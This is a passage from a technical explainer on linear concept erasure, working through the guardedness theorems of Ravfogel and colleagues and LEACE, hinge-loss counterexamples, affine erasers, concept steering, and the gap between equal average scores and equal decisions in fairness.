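which is a constant predictor. Because the loss is convex, the constant b does at least as well as the predictor we started with. No linear predictor can beat the best constant one. The result also agrees with the theorem in *LEACE* that linear guardedness amounts to equal class means, since both groups average (0, 0).

Now train a log-linear classifier with four output classes, one per quadrant. Its weights are the four points themselves, multiplied by a positive number α:

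| Point | Gender | Class 1: α(x₁ + x₂) | Class 2: α(−x₁ + x₂) | Class 3: α(−x₁ − x₂) | Class 4: α(x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | woman | 2α | 0 | −2α | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | man | 0 | 2α | 0 | −2α |
| (−1, −1) | woman | −2α | 0 | 2α | 0 |
| (1, −1) | man | 0 | −2α | 0 | 2α |

At each point, the class for that point's quadrant has the highest score. Softmax gives this class a probability of e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + 2 + e^(−2α)), which is about 78% for α = 1 and 99.5% for α = 3. The decision is correct for any positive α, and it reveals gender completely, because classes 1 and 3 contain only women and classes 2 and 4 only men. A second log-linear model can predict gender from the one-hot decision by giving positive weights to classes 1 and 3 and negative weights to classes 2 and 4.

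The women's scores and the men's scores both average zero in every column of the table, but they differ in spread. In the column for class 1, the women have 2α and −2α, while both men have 0. A linear predictor cannot exploit this difference in spread, but choosing the highest score can reveal it.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that in some dataset the four points were surgeons, attorneys, teachers and nurses, and that all the surgeons and teachers were women and all the attorneys and nurses were men. A classifier trained only to predict occupation would learn to identify the quadrant, which would also reveal the gender.

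Three output classes are enough to reveal the concept in full if the scores may include constants. With the scores x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1, the classifier puts the women at (1, 1) in the first class, both groups of men in the second, and the women at (−1, −1) in the third. An innocuous-looking classifier with outputs such as positive, neutral and negative could therefore reveal the concept.

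### From quadrants to other regions

Theorem 3.4 extends the example to more dimensions and to boundaries at any angle. K flat boundaries through the origin, each perpendicular to a vector θₖ, divide the space into regions. Ravfogel and colleagues call a distribution *K-Voronoi* if each region contains only one value of the concept. In the four-cluster example, the two axes are the boundaries and the quadrants are the regions.

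The theorem states that, for such a distribution, some log-linear classifier makes decisions whose V-information about the concept is arbitrarily close to 1 bit (0.693 nats), the maximum when the two groups are equally common. This is true no matter how well the representation is guarded against log-linear models. The classifier needs one output class per region.

To build it, note on which side of each boundary a region lies. Let ι_j(k) be +1 if θₖ·x is positive throughout region j, and −1 if it is negative. The weights for class j are then

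α × (ι_j(1)θ₁ + … + ι_j(K)θ_K)

For a point x in region j, boundary k contributes α(ι_j(k) − ι_m(k)) θₖ·x to the difference between the score for class j and the score for another class m. This contribution is zero if regions j and m lie on the same side of the boundary, and 2α|θₖ·x|, which is positive, if they lie on opposite sides. Two different regions lie on opposite sides of at least one boundary, so class j always has the higher score.

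The ratio of the two softmax probabilities is e raised to this difference. As α grows, the ratio grows without bound and the probability of class j approaches 1. (The printed proof mistakenly gives the limit of the ratio as 1.) The decision thus identifies the region, and a second log-linear model can assign each region its concept value.

The proof never uses the assumption that the representation is guarded, so the construction works on any data with this arrangement. Guardedness does not prevent the arrangement. With enough boundaries, we could split almost any finite dataset into regions containing one gender each, but many of those regions would hold a single biography, and the classifier would have memorized its training data. The theorem is more worrying when a few boundaries are enough and the same regions also separate new data. We would have to test BERT's representations to find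 out whether they are like that.

### How far the two-class result reaches

The four clusters also show a limit of Theorem 3.2. Suppose a classifier has two outputs and chooses between them by whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 2 at (1, 1), 0 at both of the men's points and −2 at (−1, −1). If we read "greater than 1" as "woman", the classifier is right at three of the four points, or for 75% of the biographies, even though these representations are guarded against all log-linear models.

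The two facts are compatible because cross-entropy depends on how wrong a score is. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is −3 for the women at (−1, −1), which gives "man" a probability of about 0.95. Their loss of 3.05 outweighs the improvement at the other three points, so the average loss is 0.997, worse than the 0.693 of the best constant predictor. Discretization removes this penalty because scores of −3 and −0.1 then lead to the same probability.

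With δ = 0.75, the best constant predictor in the discretized family is right for half of the biographies, and its loss is

−0.5 ln 0.75 − 0.5 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.837

The rule above is right for three quarters of them, and its loss is

−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.562

The discretized V-information is therefore at least 0.27 nats. This is also the maximum, because no flat boundary classifies all four points correctly. The data are guarded against ordinary log-linear models but not against the discretized family, and Theorem 3.2 does not cover them.

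More generally, a discretized model's loss depends only on how often it is right. For δ above ½, the V-information of the family is

(best accuracy with X − accuracy of the majority guess) × ln(δ / (1 − δ))

So the theorem is about accuracy. Its premise is closer to the 2020 definition of guardedness, under which no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the majority class, than to log-linear guardedness.

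When the two groups are equally common, this premise is much stronger than log-linear guardedness. It holds for every ε only if every cutoff in every direction selects equal shares of women and men. A theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold implies that the two groups then have the same distribution, so the representation is fully independent of gender. With unequal groups, neither condition implies the other. In the previous section's table of 100 biographies, no classifier beats the 70% majority guess, so the discretized V-information is zero, but a log-linear model gains 0.0354 nats.

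Even a two-class decision can therefore leak information about gender to ordinary log-linear models. On the four clusters, the representation gives these models no such information, but the decision x₁ + x₂ > 1 gives them 0.216 nats, nearly a third of the total, because everyone with a positive decision is a woman and two thirds of the others are men. The paper's abstract accordingly limits the two-class result to "certain assumptions". Another version of the abstract, under the title *Linear Guardedness and its Implications*, omits this qualification, so a reader could easily take the result to apply to any log-linearly guarded representation.

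### The experiments on biographies

To see how much leaks in practice, Ravfogel and colleagues used the occupation biographies from *Bias in Bios*. De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected these from sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, taken between 2014 and 2018. They searched for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and the median biography has 72 tokens (words or punctuation marks). The version in the 2023 experiments is slightly smaller than the original because some pages had disappeared. It has 255,710 biographies for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing.

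Ravfogel and colleagues took BERT's last-layer representation of each biography, reduced it to 256 dimensions, and removed gender with a projection from the minimax game described in the previous section. New log-linear models trained on the projected representations were less than two percentage points more accurate at predicting gender than always guessing the more common gender.

They then drew 15 random pairs of occupations, such as physician and nurse, and estimated the V-information about gender in three ways:

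- **From the original representation.** A log-linear model predicted gender from the vectors before erasure, which gives an idea of how much there was to leak.
- **Through an ordinary occupation classifier.** One log-linear model learned to tell the two occupations apart on the guarded vectors. Another then predicted gender from its decisions.
- **Through a classifier chosen to leak.** They trained both models together to predict gender, so that the first one's decisions no longer had to match any occupation and could carry as much about gender as possible.

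Choosing a class has no useful gradient, so in the last setup they trained without this step and applied it afterwards. This did not increase the loss. They estimated all three quantities on held-out biographies for a range of values of δ, and rounded the probabilities only after training.

The original vectors contained a lot of information about gender. The classifiers chosen to leak revealed some of it, and the ordinary occupation classifiers revealed much less. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to the projection's imperfect performance on new data. They may be right, but the four clusters suggest another possible cause. A two-class decision can leak even when the projection protects perfectly against ordinary log-linear models. The accuracy check might not have revealed this problem, because on the four clusters a log-linear model trained with cross-entropy ends up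 with zero weights and 50% accuracy, although a cutoff with 75% accuracy exists.

The protection failed with more output classes. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the leaking setup with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 classes, and 4 to 8 were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. Additional classes help by allowing more boundaries rather than by adding capacity, since a two-class decision can already carry the one bit that a two-valued gender label needs. BERT's guarded representations apparently resemble the data in Theorem 3.4, at least closely enough for a few regions to separate most women from most men.

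How serious this leak is depends on who chooses the classifier. The pair of log-linear models in the leaking setup is equivalent to a small neural network with one hidden layer of 4 to 8 units, and researchers already knew that nonlinear networks can find gender after linear erasure. Anyone who holds the guarded vectors can train such a network directly. The experiment adds that each half of the network is an ordinary log-linear classifier, so a rule that allowed only such classifiers on the guarded vectors would not keep gender hidden from someone who can choose the output classes and see the decisions.

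There is less evidence about classifiers that were not trained to reveal the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested ordinary occupation classifiers only on pairs of occupations, where they found little leakage. All the results for 4 or more classes come from classifiers trained to reveal gender. The researchers note that the existence of a leaking classifier does not mean that common ones leak.

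The 2020 experiments in *Null It Out* include classifiers for all 28 occupations, trained on guarded BERT vectors. For each occupation, Ravfogel and colleagues compared the share of women whom the classifier labeled correctly with the share of men. The root-mean-square gap across occupations fell from 0.184 before erasure to 0.095 after it. The gaps still tended to favor women in occupations with more women, although this correlation fell from 0.883 to 0.470. These figures show that the decisions still differed between men and women in the same occupation, which should not have happened if the final layer had been unable to take gender into account. They do not measure how well someone could infer gender from the decisions alone.

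## 2023: the proof that linear guardedness means equal class means

Both theorems in the previous section assume the representation is already guarded. Under the 2022 definition, the only way to establish this was to find the best log-linear model and measure its loss, and the result applied only to cross-entropy. The 2023 theorem by Belrose and colleagues covers every convex loss, and anyone with the labels can check its condition by computing class means.

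### The worst possible representation

Their definition describes a worst case. Fix a concept Z, a family V of predictors that includes all the constant ones, and a set of losses. For any representation and any loss in the set, there is a lowest average loss that the family can reach. X guards Z if no other representation would make this lowest loss higher:

inf over f in V of E[L(f(X), Z)] ≥ inf over f in V of E[L(f(X′), Z)]

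for every loss L in the set and every X′. Here X′ can be any random vector with the same number of coordinates and a finite mean, including one that has nothing to do with the biographies. Someone who wanted to frustrate the predictors could not have chosen worse numbers for them than X.

*Linear guardedness* is the case in which V contains all linear predictors b + Wx and the set of losses contains every nonnegative loss that is convex in the scores. The definition also assumes that X has a finite mean and that every class has positive probability.

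Nobody can compare X with every conceivable representation, but one comparison turns out to be enough. Belrose and colleagues call the best constant predictor's loss the *trivially attainable loss*:

L_τ = inf over b of E[L(b, Z)]

On the 70/30 split from the background section, L_τ is 0.611 for cross-entropy, 0.21 for squared error and 0.60 for the hinge loss. If the representation is zero for every input, every predictor gives a constant output, so the lowest loss on this representation is L_τ.

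Suppose X guards Z. Then the lowest loss on X is at least the lowest loss on the all-zero representation, which is L_τ. It is also at most L_τ, because the family includes the constant predictors. So it equals L_τ, and no predictor in the family does better on X than the best constant one.

Conversely, suppose that no predictor on X beats the best constant predictor, so the minimum loss on X is L_τ. Constant predictors are also available on any other representation, so the minimum loss there is at most L_τ. No representation has a higher minimum loss than X, so X guards Z.

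This argument uses neither linearity nor convexity. It works equally well for a family of neural networks or for the 0–1 loss.

It also shows that the new definition matches the 2022 condition, without its tolerance, when cross-entropy is the only loss in the set. The lowest loss on X is then H_V(Z | X) and the trivially attainable loss is H_V(Z), so X guards Z exactly when their difference, the V-information, is zero. Even a millionth of a nat of V-information means that X does not guard Z.

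For linear predictors and convex losses, Belrose and colleagues proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
- For every convex loss, no linear predictor beats the best constant one.
- Every class mean E[X | Z = j] equals the overall mean E[X].
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every position of the one-hot label.

They add a condition about average scores, statistical parity, which the next section takes up.

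### Why equal means are enough

The background section showed that a convex loss never increases when we replace two scores with their average. *Jensen's inequality* extends this to any number of scores, so the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score.

Take any linear predictor b + Wx and look at one class at a time. Because the predictor is linear, its average score in class j is b + W E[X | Z = j], the score it would give to the class mean. Jensen's inequality then gives

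E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ Σ over j of P(Z = j) × L(b + W E[X | Z = j], j)

The right-hand side is the loss the predictor would have if every biography sat exactly at the mean of its class. If all the class means equal E[X], this becomes

Σ over j of P(Z = j) × L(b + W E[X], j)

Every input now gets the same score, b + W E[X], so this is the loss of a constant predictor and cannot be below L_τ. Therefore no linear predictor can achieve a loss below L_τ, for any convex loss function.

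The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the groups or the number of coordinates. It would still apply if the women's representations formed one tight cluster and the men's a dozen scattered ones. But when the means differ, the inequality gives little information. In the earlier table of 100 biographies, the women's mean is 0.6 and the men's about 0.31. If every representation equaled its class mean, a linear predictor could separate the groups perfectly, and the bound on its cross-entropy would be zero.

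He and colleagues also note that when the loss is strictly convex, as the logistic loss is, any spread in the scores within a class increases it. A linear probe trained to the optimum on data with equal class means therefore gives every input the same score.

### Why guardedness forces equal means

The converse comes from asking whether a small change to the best constant predictor would help. Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, with 30% women, and consider cross-entropy. If a predictor gives a biography the probability p of describing a woman, then raising its score slightly changes the loss at the rate p − Z. The best constant predictor has p = 0.3 everywhere. If we now move the weight on coordinate i away from zero, the average loss changes at the rate

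E[(0.3 − Z)Xᵢ] = 0.3 E[Xᵢ] − E[Z Xᵢ] = 0.3 (E[Xᵢ] − E[Xᵢ | woman])

If the constant predictor is optimal, this rate must be zero, since otherwise a small weight with the right sign would lower the loss. So the women's mean equals the overall mean in every coordinate, and so does the men's.

In the table of 100 biographies, the single coordinate has an overall mean of 0.4 and a mean of 0.6 among women. The loss therefore changes at a rate of 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.06, so increasing the weight from 0 to 0.01 lowers it by about 0.0006 nats. The biographies met the 2020 definition, but they are not linearly guarded because their two class means differ.

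With more than two classes, the softmax model has a score for each class, and the calculation is the same for each of them. If the model gives class i the probability pᵢ, raising the score for class i changes the loss at the rate pᵢ − 1 for inputs in class i and pᵢ for all others. The best constant predictor sets pᵢ = P(Z = i). The average loss then stops falling only if

P(Z = i) × E[X] − P(Z = i) × E[X | Z = i] = 0

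Since P(Z = i) is positive, the mean of class i equals the overall mean.

Belrose and colleagues state this step more generally, for any loss with bounded derivatives where raising a class's score changes the loss at the same nonzero rate no matter which other class is the true one. Cross-entropy qualifies because that rate is pᵢ.

This proof uses only cross-entropy, although linear guardedness covers every convex loss. If a representation is guarded under cross-entropy, its class means are equal, and equal class means guard it under every other convex loss. Exact log-linear guardedness and linear guardedness are therefore the same condition.

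### The link to covariance

Let Zⱼ be position j of the one-hot label. The product XᵢZⱼ equals Xᵢ inside class j and 0 outside it, which gives

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = E[XᵢZⱼ] − E[Xᵢ]E[Zⱼ] = P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

Because P(Z = j) is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when the mean of class j equals the overall mean in coordinate i. The cross-covariance matrix is therefore zero exactly when all the class means are equal.

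A blog post by EleutherAI, Belrose's research group, gives another form of the identity, in which the column of the cross-covariance matrix for class j equals P(Z = j) × (1 − P(Z = j)) times the difference between the mean of class j and the mean of everyone else. In the table of 100 biographies, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.314) ≈ 0.06, which is the rate above with its sign reversed.

### Which losses force equal means

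With one-hot labels, squared error gives the same result as cross-entropy. At the best constant prediction, the derivative of the average squared error with respect to the weight on coordinate i for output j is −2 Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ), so the constant is optimal only if every such covariance is zero.

The hinge loss does not always force equal means, and the table of 100 biographies is again an example:

| | Women | Men | Lowest total hinge loss in the row |
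|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 18 | 22 | 36 |
| X = 0 | 12 | 48 | 24 |

A linear predictor can choose one score for each row. With men labeled +1, a score s between −1 and 1 in the top row gives a total hinge loss of 18(1 + s) for the women and 22(1 − s) for the men. The sum, 40 − 4s, is lowest at s = 1, where it is 36. The bottom row's loss is also lowest at s = 1, where it totals 24. The best linear predictor therefore gives both rows the same score, and its average loss is 0.60, the same as that of the best constant predictor, even though the class means differ (0.6 and 0.31).

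The reason is the corner in the hinge loss. The men's loss is zero at a score of 1 and rises as soon as the score drops. Lowering the score in the top row would reduce the loss for 18 women but increase it for 22 men, and raising it would increase the women's loss without reducing the men's.

Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999), in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, worked out exactly when this happens. They studied the support vector machine, a classifier that minimizes the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights, and asked when training would set every weight to zero. Suppose the smaller class has n members. All the weights are zero at the optimum exactly when we can give each member of the larger class a number between 0 and 1, so that

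- the numbers add up to n, and
- the sum of the larger class's points, each multiplied by its number, equals the sum of the smaller class's points.

If every number is 0 or 1, this means the larger class contains a subgroup of size n with the same mean as the smaller class. In the table, 18 of the men with X = 1 and 12 of the men with X = 0 form such a subgroup, and the other 40 men do not matter. If the two classes have the same size, every number has to be 1, so even the hinge loss forces equal means.

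Rifkin and colleagues thought the condition was too strict to expect in practice. That is reasonable for ordinary training data, but people who erase concepts change the data until predictors fail. If they tune an eraser against the hinge loss alone, on a concept with unequal classes, they could stop too early. The hinge-based measure from 2021, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues used to choose a projection, has this weakness.

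Restatements of the theorem sometimes omit this detail. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) define guardedness for a single convex loss and then state that it is equivalent to equal class means. Equal means imply guardedness for any convex loss, but guardedness implies equal means only for suitable losses. The table is a counterexample for the hinge loss.

### Labels as numbers and continuous concepts

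The covariance condition also depends on how we write the labels. Suppose that a third of a set of product reviews are negative, a third neutral and a third positive, and that we code them as Z = −1, 0 and 1. Let the representation have one coordinate, X = Z², which is 0 for neutral reviews and 1 for the rest. Then

Cov(X, Z) = E[Z³] − E[Z²]E[Z] = 0 − ⅔ × 0 = 0

The class means, however, are 1, 0 and 1. The covariances with one-hot labels are 1/9, −2/9 and 1/9, which reveal a leak that the covariance with the number Z does not. A log-linear model can identify every neutral review, which lowers the cross-entropy from 1.099 nats to nearly 0.462.

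With two classes, the coding doesn't affect whether the covariance is zero, because replacing 0 and 1 with any other two distinct numbers multiplies the covariance by a nonzero constant.

For concepts that are numbers, such as a person's age, Belrose and colleagues prove the result only for squared error. The argument with the all-zero representation doesn't depend on classes, and in ordinary least-squares regression the best weights are zero exactly when the covariance is zero. If a representation has zero covariance with age, no linear predictor of age has a lower mean squared error than always guessing the average age.

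Under other convex losses, a linear predictor of the concept can still beat the best constant guess. In the example X = Z², where Z is equally often −1, 0 or 1, we can treat Z as a quantity to predict. Suppose the penalty is 0.9 per unit for guessing too low and 0.1 per unit for guessing too high, a convex loss suited to estimating the 90th percentile. The best constant guess is 1, and its average loss is 0.1 × (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 0.1. The linear predictor that guesses X is exactly right when Z is 0 or 1 and too high by 2 when Z is −1. Its average loss is 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067, although X and Z have zero covariance.

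The argument from Jensen's inequality does not require classes either. If the representation had the same mean at every age, no linear predictor could beat a constant prediction under any convex loss. This condition is much stronger than zero covariance, and it is hard to check when few people in a dataset share an exact age. Splitting age into bands would make the original theorem apply, with the bands as classes, but it would guarantee nothing about age differences within a band.

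### A test for erasers

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + c, where P is a matrix and c is a fixed vector. Let Σ_XZ be the cross-covariance matrix before erasure. Adding a constant does not affect a covariance, and multiplying X by a matrix multiplies the cross-covariance by the same matrix:

Cov(PX + c, Z) = P Σ_XZ

The erased representation is therefore linearly guarded exactly when P Σ_XZ = 0, meaning that P sends every column of the cross-covariance matrix to zero, whatever the vector c is. With k classes, at most k − 1 of the columns are linearly independent, because the entries of a one-hot label sum to 1. This is why Belrose and colleagues needed to remove only 17 dimensions from BERT's representations to erase 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than guessing the majority class.

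They illustrate the test with four equally likely points. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) are labeled +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) are labeled −1. (With the coordinates swapped, this is the example with the noise n that showed the weakness of iterative nullspace projection.) The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the covariance of X with the label is (0, 1).

The obvious eraser deletes the second coordinate. It is an *orthogonal* projection, which moves each point straight onto a line, at a right angle. An *oblique* projection moves points onto a line at some other angle, and here it replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first. Written row by row, the matrices are

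P_orthogonal = [1 0; 0 0] and P_oblique = [1 0; 1 0]

Both matrices have a second column of zeros, so both send (0, 1) to (0, 0) and pass the test. They move the points as follows:

| Point | Label | Orthogonal projection | Squared distance | Oblique projection | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
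| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |

After either projection, both groups have the mean (0, 0). In this small example they also occupy the same two points, so their positions contain no information about the label. The average squared distance is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for the oblique one.

The orthogonal projection moves the points further than the oblique one, even though it takes each point to the nearest place on its line. The test restricts only what P sends to zero, so we can choose the line on which the points land, and a line that follows the slope of the data is closer to them. The first coordinate helps predict the second coordinate but not the label, and the oblique projection uses it to restore part of what it removed.

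### The eraser that changes least

LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the affine eraser that passes the test with the smallest average squared change to the representation. Let A be a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Let A⁺ be the matrix that undoes this, and let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the columns of A Σ_XZ. Then

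r(x) = x − A⁺QA(x − E[X])

The formula centers and whitens x, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

For two classes, the formula becomes easier to read. Let σ be the covariance of X with the label, which points along the difference between the class means, and let β be the weights of the best linear predictor of the label under squared error. Then

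r(x) = x − [β·(x − E[X]) / β·σ] σ

The eraser computes how far the predictor's score for x is from the average score, then moves x along the difference in means until its score equals that average. For the four points, β = (−1, 1) and σ = (0, 1), so β·σ = 1. The point (1, 2) has a score of 1 and moves to (1, 2) − (0, 1) = (1, 1). The point (1, 0) has a score of −1 and also moves to (1, 1). LEACE is the oblique projection from the table. Iterative nullspace projection also uses a classifier's score, but it moves points along the classifier's weights, so a difference in means can remain.

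The average squared change depends on how we measure distance. For example, we might count a change in the first coordinate ten times as heavily as a change in the second. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same eraser is optimal for every such weighting. Each coordinate of the output can be found separately, as the linear function of X closest to the original coordinate among those uncorrelated with the concept, so the weight on a coordinate doesn't affect its solution.

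Other methods also pass the test with the right settings, and some came before the theorem. Mean projection, from the 2022 paper *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removes the direction between two class means. Spectral attribute removal, by Shun Shao and colleagues, removes directions computed from the cross-covariance matrix, and passes if it removes all of them. Fair PCA is a version of principal component analysis, which compresses data to fewer dimensions while keeping as much variation as possible. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023), Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues first wanted compressed data from which no function could recover a person's group. Because no linear compression may achieve this, they required only that every linear function be uncorrelated with the group, and showed that this is equivalent to the group means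 being equal. Belrose and colleagues added the link to predictors' losses.

Kleindessner and colleagues also describe a case in which equal means imply full independence. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, they can differ only in their means, so equal means make the distributions identical. Real representations may not have this form.

An eraser can pass the test and still do a lot of damage. A matrix of zeros passes, for instance. Belrose and colleagues compared two less extreme erasers by removing part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, one layer after another. They measured how badly the models then predicted text, in bits per byte. For Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the results were:

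| Erasure at every layer | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| Spectral attribute removal, all directions | 3.24 |
| For comparison: predicting from word frequencies alone | 2.90 |

Both erasers guard the representations against linear predictors of part of speech, but spectral removal left the model performing worse than a simple frequency count. An experimenter who used only spectral removal would have concluded that the model depends on part of speech far more than the LEACE result suggests. Even the LEACE figure may include some damage to other information, because the smallest possible change can still do harm.

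LEACE's oblique projections can lengthen a vector, and in these experiments the representations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation broke down. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the one from spectral removal. If two matrices both send Σ_XZ to zero, so does any weighted average of them, and the mixture therefore passes the test. Averaging was a problem in the minimax game of 2022, but not here, because the test does not require P to be a projection.

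An even smaller change is possible if the eraser uses each input's true label. For two equally common classes, EleutherAI's version adds half the difference in means to every member of one class and subtracts it from every member of the other. The result has equal class means, so it is linearly guarded, but the edit can make the concept easier for nonlinear classifiers to detect. Suppose a coordinate is 0 or 1 with equal chance for men, and is 1 for three quarters of the women and 0 for the rest. The means are 0.5 and 0.75, and the best guess of gender is right 62.5% of the time. After the edit, the men have the values 0.125 and 1.125 and the women −0.125 and 0.875. Both means are now 0.625, but each person's gender can be identified from the exact value. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than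 networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it applies the same map to every input regardless of the label.

### From erasing a concept to switching it

Researchers have since used the theorem for *steering*, which changes a model's representations while it generates text or images to change what it produces. Singh and colleagues point out that removing the concept of toxicity might make a language model produce more toxic text, because the model could no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text. They therefore change only the representations of toxic text, so that their mean matches the mean for harmless text. The smallest such change adds the difference between the two means to every toxic representation. Many people already steered models by adding such a vector, and this result gives a reason for doing so.

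In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) start from the covariance condition. A common way to steer a model away from a concept is to take the difference in means, scale it to length 1, and subtract each representation's component along it. They proved that this method is the same as LEACE if the data have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. On other data, the method still passes the null-space test because it removes the direction of the cross-covariance, but it may change the representation more than necessary. On the four points above, it is the orthogonal projection, with an average squared change of 2.

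They then replace zero with other targets. To swap a concept with its opposite, they require the covariance to change sign:

Cov(r(X), Z) = −Cov(X, Z)

The smallest change that does this moves every point in the same direction as LEACE, but twice as far. On the four points, the two groups swap exactly, with (1, 2) and (1, 0) trading places, and (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) doing the same.

Swapping in both directions can be a disadvantage. When Gaintseva and colleagues used this method to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, the score for how well images requested as motorcycles matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 53.3. Their more general method, MidSteer, requires the new covariance with the first concept to equal the old covariance with the second. It turned horses into motorcycles about as successfully and left the motorcycle score at 70.7.

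The 2023 theorem supports only part of this work. It shows that linear predictors cannot use a representation to predict a concept when the covariance between the two is zero, which is why covariance is a sensible quantity to control. The evidence that a model will draw a motorcycle once the covariance has a particular nonzero value comes from the experiments, not from the theorem. The null-space condition has become a standard building block. For example, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses it to define linear erasure within a broader framework for editing concepts.

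## 2023: equal average scores and equal decisions

People who hide gender in biographies usually want to use the biographies for another task, such as predicting occupations. By the fifth condition in *LEACE*, if the biographies are linearly guarded, every linear predictor has the same average score in every group. For example, a linear occupation classifier gives women and men the same average score for "nurse", and likewise for every other occupation.

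This condition applies to scores. Fairness law and research mostly concern decisions, such as who gets an interview, and decisions can be very unequal even when the average scores are the same.

### The fifth condition

Belrose and colleagues adapted their definition of *statistical parity* from earlier work by Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey. A function f has statistical parity with respect to Z if

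E[f(X) | Z = z] = E[f(X)] for every value z of the concept.

The theorem is that every linear predictor has statistical parity exactly when all the class means are equal. One direction follows from the fact that the average of a linear function is the function of the average. If every class mean equals E[X], then

E[b + WX | Z = z] = b + W E[X | Z = z] = b + W E[X] = E[b + WX].

For the other direction, suppose every linear predictor has parity. The function that returns x unchanged is a linear predictor, with b = 0 and the identity matrix as W. Its parity means that E[X | Z = z] = E[X], so the class means are equal.

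The proof does not depend on a loss or a training method, so parity holds for a predictor trained on any task, even a predictor designed to reveal gender. Parity is also easy to check, because parity for each coordinate implies parity for every linear combination of them. In the earlier table of 100 biographies, the single coordinate averaged 0.6 for women and about 0.31 for men. The predictor 10X therefore averages 6 for women and about 3.1 for men, so parity fails.

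### From scores to decisions

The definition of statistical parity allows f to be any function, including a thresholded classifier. If f is 1 for the people a company interviews and 0 for everyone else, its average in a group is the share of that group the company interviews. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) make this observation about hiring software in *Local Law 144*. For yes-or-no outputs, equal averages and equal selection rates are the same condition, which fairness researchers call demographic parity.

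When scores can take a range of values, groups can have equal average scores without receiving equal decisions. Filippi and colleagues therefore apply a stricter condition to scores, requiring the share of a group that scores at least z to be the same in every group, for every z. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) distinguishes a "strong" form of demographic parity for continuous outputs from a "weak" form, which requires only equal average scores. The strong form implies the weak one, but not the reverse.

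The fifth condition guarantees only this weak form. The list of equivalent conditions in *LEACE* uses the phrase "linear classifier", which a reader could easily take to mean a classifier that outputs decisions. But the proof applies only when the output is b + Wx, and the output no longer has that form once a cutoff is applied.

### A guarded coordinate that predicts gender 90% of the time

An example with a single coordinate shows how far apart scores and decisions can be. Half the people are women, and X has these values:

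| | Common value (90% of the group) | Rare value (10% of the group) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +1 | −9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0 |
| Men | −1 | +9 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0 |

The class means are equal, so X is linearly guarded. Yet the rule "woman if X is above 0" correctly classifies 90% of both the women and the men. A company that used X as a hiring score and interviewed everyone above 0 would interview 90% of the women and 10% of the men.

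Logistic regression does not find this rule. With a weight of 1 on X and no constant, the loss is 0.31 nats for a woman with the common value but 9.0 nats for a woman with the rare value, because the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to her being a man. The average loss is 1.18, well above the 0.693 of the best constant predictor. Reducing the weight to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.704, which is still above 0.693. The best weight is zero, so the trained model gives everyone a 50% probability and is right half the time. A tester with one coordinate could find the 90% rule by trying every cutoff, but several hundred coordinates have far too many directions to try.

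The accuracy can be higher. If X is +1 for 99% of the women and −99 for the rest, with the signs reversed for men, the means are still zero and the same cutoff is right 99% of the time. The accuracy can never reach 100%, because if every woman scored above the cutoff and every man below it, the women's average would be higher.

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal average probabilities either. Suppose a classifier trained for some other task uses X as its score. The logistic function, the two-class form of softmax, turns a score of 1 into a probability of 73% and a score of −9 into about 0.01%. The average probability is then 66% for women and 34% for men, although the average scores are equal.

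In *Retiring ΔDP* (2023), Han, Jiang and colleagues give a similar example with probabilities. In one group, four people have a predicted probability of 0.4 and one has 0.9. In the other, all six have 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a rule that accepts everyone with at least 0.5 accepts one person in five from the first group and everyone from the second. They found the same pattern when they trained a neural network on US census data about employment, with a penalty for differences between men's and women's average probabilities. The averages became almost equal, but the distributions still differed.

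### How unequal decisions cancel out

There is an exact relationship between average scores and decisions. For each possible cutoff, take the share of women above it minus the share of men above it. Adding up these differences over all cutoffs gives the difference between the two average scores. Equal averages therefore mean that the cutoffs favoring women and the cutoffs favoring men cancel out. In the example:

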